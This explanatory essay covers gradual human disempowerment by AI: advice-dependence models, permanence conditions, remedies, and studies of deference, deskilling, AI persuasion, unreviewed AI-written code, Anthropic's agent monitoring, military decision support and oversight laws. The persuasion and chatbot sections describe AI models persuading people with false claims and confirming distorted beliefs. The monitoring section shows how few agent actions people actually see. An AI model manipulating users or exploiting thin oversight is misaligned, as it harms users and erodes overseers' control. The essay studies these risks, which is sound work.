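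Individual users can also become less able to achieve their goals without AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally models a person who takes advice from an AI. It measures disempowerment as the gap between what the person could have achieved alone at the start and what their later behaviour can be expected to achieve, judged by their original goals. As the adviser's influence grows, the person can achieve less without its advice, even if their goals never change. A benevolent adviser makes up for some of this loss, so a user could be better off overall and still find it harder to stop using the adviser. The result holds only under the model's assumptions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects such individual losses to a wider loss of human control, which could follow if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone despite serving human values badly.

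Another defence is that owners and voters would keep their legal rights, so shareholders could still dismiss a board and parliaments could still repeal a law. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that property doesn't guarantee power, but the aristocrats lost power to other people, so it is weak evidence that all humans could lose power to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki make the better reply that a person may approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and that an organisation may have the right to switch off a system it can't work without.

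Delegation can also be reversed, at least while people remember how to do the work. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they don't practise, and that nobody can then step in when the system fails. If Kenya stopped training clinical officers and later wanted to resume, it still could, but at considerable expense. It would first have to find people able to teach them, then wait at least four years for the first new officers.

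### What would make the loss permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki set two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, and they must have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Heavy dependence isn't enough, and neither is a failure to recover by a particular date. Meaningful influence requires that people can change a system's aims, challenge its decisions and replace it, but not that a person approves every action.

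By that standard, Kenya would permanently lose human control of its clinics only if it could not retrain staff, hire them from abroad, switch to another system or elect a government willing to do any of these things. Other countries would also have to lose these options, because otherwise people there could help. Some of the mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as automated police who stop every protest or laws too complex for anyone to amend, could remove some of these options. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* likewise holds that the loss of control becomes irreversible once people can no longer contest decisions.

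The claim that humans would lose control permanently is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody has shown how every way of regaining control would disappear at once. Partial losses that last for decades are much more plausible, and they would be bad enough to justify at least the less burdensome remedies.

### Remedies and their weak points

Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the problem first, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Boudreaux would also record how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

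If staff override the AI less often, its advice may have improved or staff may have stopped reading it. An employer could find out by occasionally inserting advice it knows is wrong and counting how many people notice. Measurement can also come too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of control until people have already given up their authority.

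Governments could go further and require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets or tax AI revenue to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to adopt it may grow faster than those that do. The tax has another weakness, which follows from their argument. A government that lives on AI revenue starts to resemble an oil state, because it depends less on taxes from its citizens.

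They also suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, but concede that giving voters more direct power could make the state more vulnerable to manipulated public opinion. They admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

Mitchell recommends "strategic friction", meaning deliberate pauses that make a person engage with the work. A pause gives people time to think, but they still need the skill to decide well. Penda's red warnings are a modest example of such a pause, and experts thought that officers still handled most of them badly.

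Regular practice would protect that skill more directly. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that organisations keep human expertise and independent fallback systems, and test switching to them. A clinic could, for instance, work without its assistant one day a month, and would lose about a twentieth of the assistant's benefit. Competitors that skipped the exercise would avoid that loss, so many organisations would probably continue it only if a regulator or an insurer required it.

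## What is known about people and institutions handing over decisions

A clinic needs such exercises only if its staff come to rely on the assistant, and researchers have only recently started to measure how often that happens. They have studied chatbot users, programmers, officials and soldiers, mostly for hours or weeks.

### People who let a chatbot judge for them

*Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with the consumer version of Claude during one week in December 2025. The ratings covered three risks: that Claude would confirm a false belief, make a moral judgement for the user, or take over a personal decision. Some users, for example, asked Claude to write a romantic message, sent it almost unchanged and came back for the next one.

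The most common severe rating was for risk of distorted beliefs, which applied to 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

These figures measure risk because the researchers couldn't see what people did after they closed the chat. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, that the user had acted against their own values. The true rates may be higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice don't always return to say so.

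Rare events are also hard for a model to count accurately. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases of distorted beliefs it counted.

Users rated the risky conversations more favorably than average. Developers use such ratings in training, which could unintentionally make the problem worse. Risky conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people sending feedback may also have changed.

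People can lose skills as well as judgement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised and involved only 19 doctors, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

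In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish school students. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Developers can therefore prevent some loss of skill if users accept a less convenient product.

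### AI that sets out to persuade

People may also defer to an AI because it argues better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

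Coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI, but the debaters drew level only when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. False claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants were very poor at noticing when their partner made things up. Studies conflict on whether tailoring a message to the listener makes it more persuasive, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

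The AI also beat professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The donation effect had disappeared after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them, which is not how an ordinary assistant works. But an official who reads an AI's long, detailed case for its own recommendation may be in a similar position, with less time to think.

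### Companies that produce more than people can check

In June 2025 a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of proposed code changes to AI in its own labels. The number of changes had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times.

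| Share of proposed changes | Before, % | April 2026, % |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

Because the total had tripled, these shares imply that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold, even though people commented on about two thirds more changes than before.

That may have been a reasonable choice. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses faults that stay hidden for months and code that nobody on the staff understands. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and the study by He and colleagues had no data on outages or other serious failures.

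The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has also become the bottleneck in Anthropic's programming. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involved) to 5. At level 4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would also find the problem and put the solution into use without a person, but Anthropic has found no work at that level.

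The figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude decides a quarter of what Anthropic researches. Anthropic also measured its own work, using its own models to rate it from Slack messages and other internal records, so the ratings may have missed spoken conversations that changed a project.

The company's monitoring figures better illustrate how little a person can see. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time. An automated monitor checks every action first and blocks about one in 47,000. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 to people. One or two employees could read those 50, even at an hour each. Other staff supervise the agents in their daily work, but nobody has published how closely.

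People don't always defer to AI. The AAAI-26 conference on AI research added AI reviews to the human reviews of submitted papers. In a survey, 53.9 per cent of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 13.8 per cent said that one had changed their view of a paper, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The second figure is self-reported, and people tend to overrate their own independence. Still, about half of respondents thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, so they weren't reading it uncritically.

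### Judges, caseworkers and recruiters

Public officials used software to score people long before they had chatbots. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overruled recommendations of release without bail more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The unequal overruling in the earlier court example therefore also happens in practice.

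*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Caseworkers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override a score. They had other information about the families to check the scores against.

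In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without advice from a simulated AI. Some versions of the AI favoured one race. With no AI or a neutral one, participants chose candidates of each race equally often. With a strongly biased AI, they followed its preference up to 90 per cent of the time. Participants had no stake in the company and knew little about the candidates beyond their applications, so experienced recruiters might resist more. But a busy recruiter with hundreds of applications may not know much more about each candidate.

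### Decision support in war

Armed forces use AI *decision-support systems* to combine sensor data, identify possible targets and suggest what to do next. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes several. Ukraine's Delta combines battlefield data and makes recommendations. The United States reportedly used its Maven Smart System extensively in the war against Iran, where information that once took hours or days to reach commanders arrived in minutes.

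In earlier American use, 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the labour saved was probably in collecting and passing on data, which needs little judgement. But if 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 once handled, each has far less time for each target.

A commander can also delegate a great deal before the first target appears. According to early reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that lists suspected fighters in Gaza, had only seconds to approve each strike. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, whoever set that level of uncertainty made the most important decision, and a careful operator could do little to correct it.

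*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003, faulty automatic identification in American Patriot missile units contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, can also be deadly. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew didn't believe it.

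*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to advice from a human analyst or an AI. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and could change their answer. After advice from an AI, people who knew least about the technology switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent of the time for those with moderate knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to make people trust it too readily, though switching was sometimes the right choice.

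Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. They switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent), while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

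Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got only 52 per cent, about what they would have scored by guessing between two answers. The civilians therefore had more reason to take advice. The surveys were also three years apart, and neither put anyone's life at risk, so they are weak evidence of how an officer would behave after approving targets all night.

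Governments agree on human control most easily where the stakes are highest. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of verification and doesn't restrict AI in systems that detect an attack or advise a leader. A president with ten minutes to respond to a warning would still make the decision but could hardly check the warning first. The wider understanding on major military operations that Bessent described in November 2026 is even vaguer.

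### Laws that require a human

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and overrule or stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. The Omnibus postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest. For most systems, the Act doesn't set a minimum time for each decision. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it also normally requires two people to confirm a match separately.

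In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Such a ban gives employees a person to argue with. But its effect depends on how much that person has to do, because even a manager who only clicks "approve" on a list of names has taken part in the decision.

EU data-protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and lenders argued that a credit score was only information for their staff. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. California's courts could take a similar view of a manager who always accepts the software's choice.

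### Deciding or only signing

Researchers often judge whether people are really making the decisions by the share of recommendations they overrule. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people in Poland into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Staff said they lacked time and feared trouble with their superiors. At Penda, clinical officers rejected nearly a quarter of the red warnings that experts reviewed.

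The time people spend on a decision is sometimes better evidence of whether they reviewed it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but if the figure is right, the doctors can't have been reading the files.

A high override rate doesn't prove that oversight works, either. Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong:

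| Reviewer | Decisions overruled | Software's errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Overrules at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95 |
| Checks carefully | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 |

The careless and the careful reviewer have the same override rate, but the careless one nearly doubles the number of errors, while the careful one cuts it by more than half. Penda's trial is more informative than the Polish figures because experts also judged whether each response was right.

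*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight required. It also warned that a nominal overseer can make a bad system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails. The Pennsylvania hotline suggests that this is too pessimistic as a general rule. Its staff had independent information and a procedure for disagreeing, while the Polish staff had little time and had reason to fear the consequences of disagreeing. If a law requires human oversight without securing the conditions for it, the overseers will mostly just sign off on the algorithm's decisions.

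### From individual deference to collective control

None of these studies measures whether a society is losing control of its institutions. Officials may sign whatever the software recommends while parliament can still change the rules, or they may check every case carefully under a system that nobody can change any more. There is also no long-run data series on collective control that could show a trend, and the rise in risky Claude conversations covers only a year of one company's feedback.

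Governments could start such a series with a few measures that they repeat every year:

| Sign | Evidence of lost influence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | The share falls | Reviewers learn to recognise the tests |
| Staff scores on the same kind of case without AI | Scores fall | New staff with less experience |
| Appeals to a person that change the result | Hardly any succeed, though courts later find many errors | Better first decisions also reduce successful appeals |
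| Time between a new law and a change in the system's decisions | The delay grows | Some laws are harder to put into practice |
| Services that can run for a week without AI | The share falls | Managers prepare for an announced test |
| Systems whose aims an official can change without the supplier | The share falls | The official has the right but not the skill |

The top two rows concern individual deference, and the other four are closer to measures of collective control. A bad result in one row could have a harmless cause, but a decline in most rows across several ministries would be hard to attribute to one.

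To tell whether using AI erodes people's skills, researchers need measurements from before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a loss of skill only because the Polish clinics had recorded how many growths their doctors found before they started using AI. A welfare office that installs an assistant in 2027 without first testing its staff will have no baseline for judging their skills in 2037.
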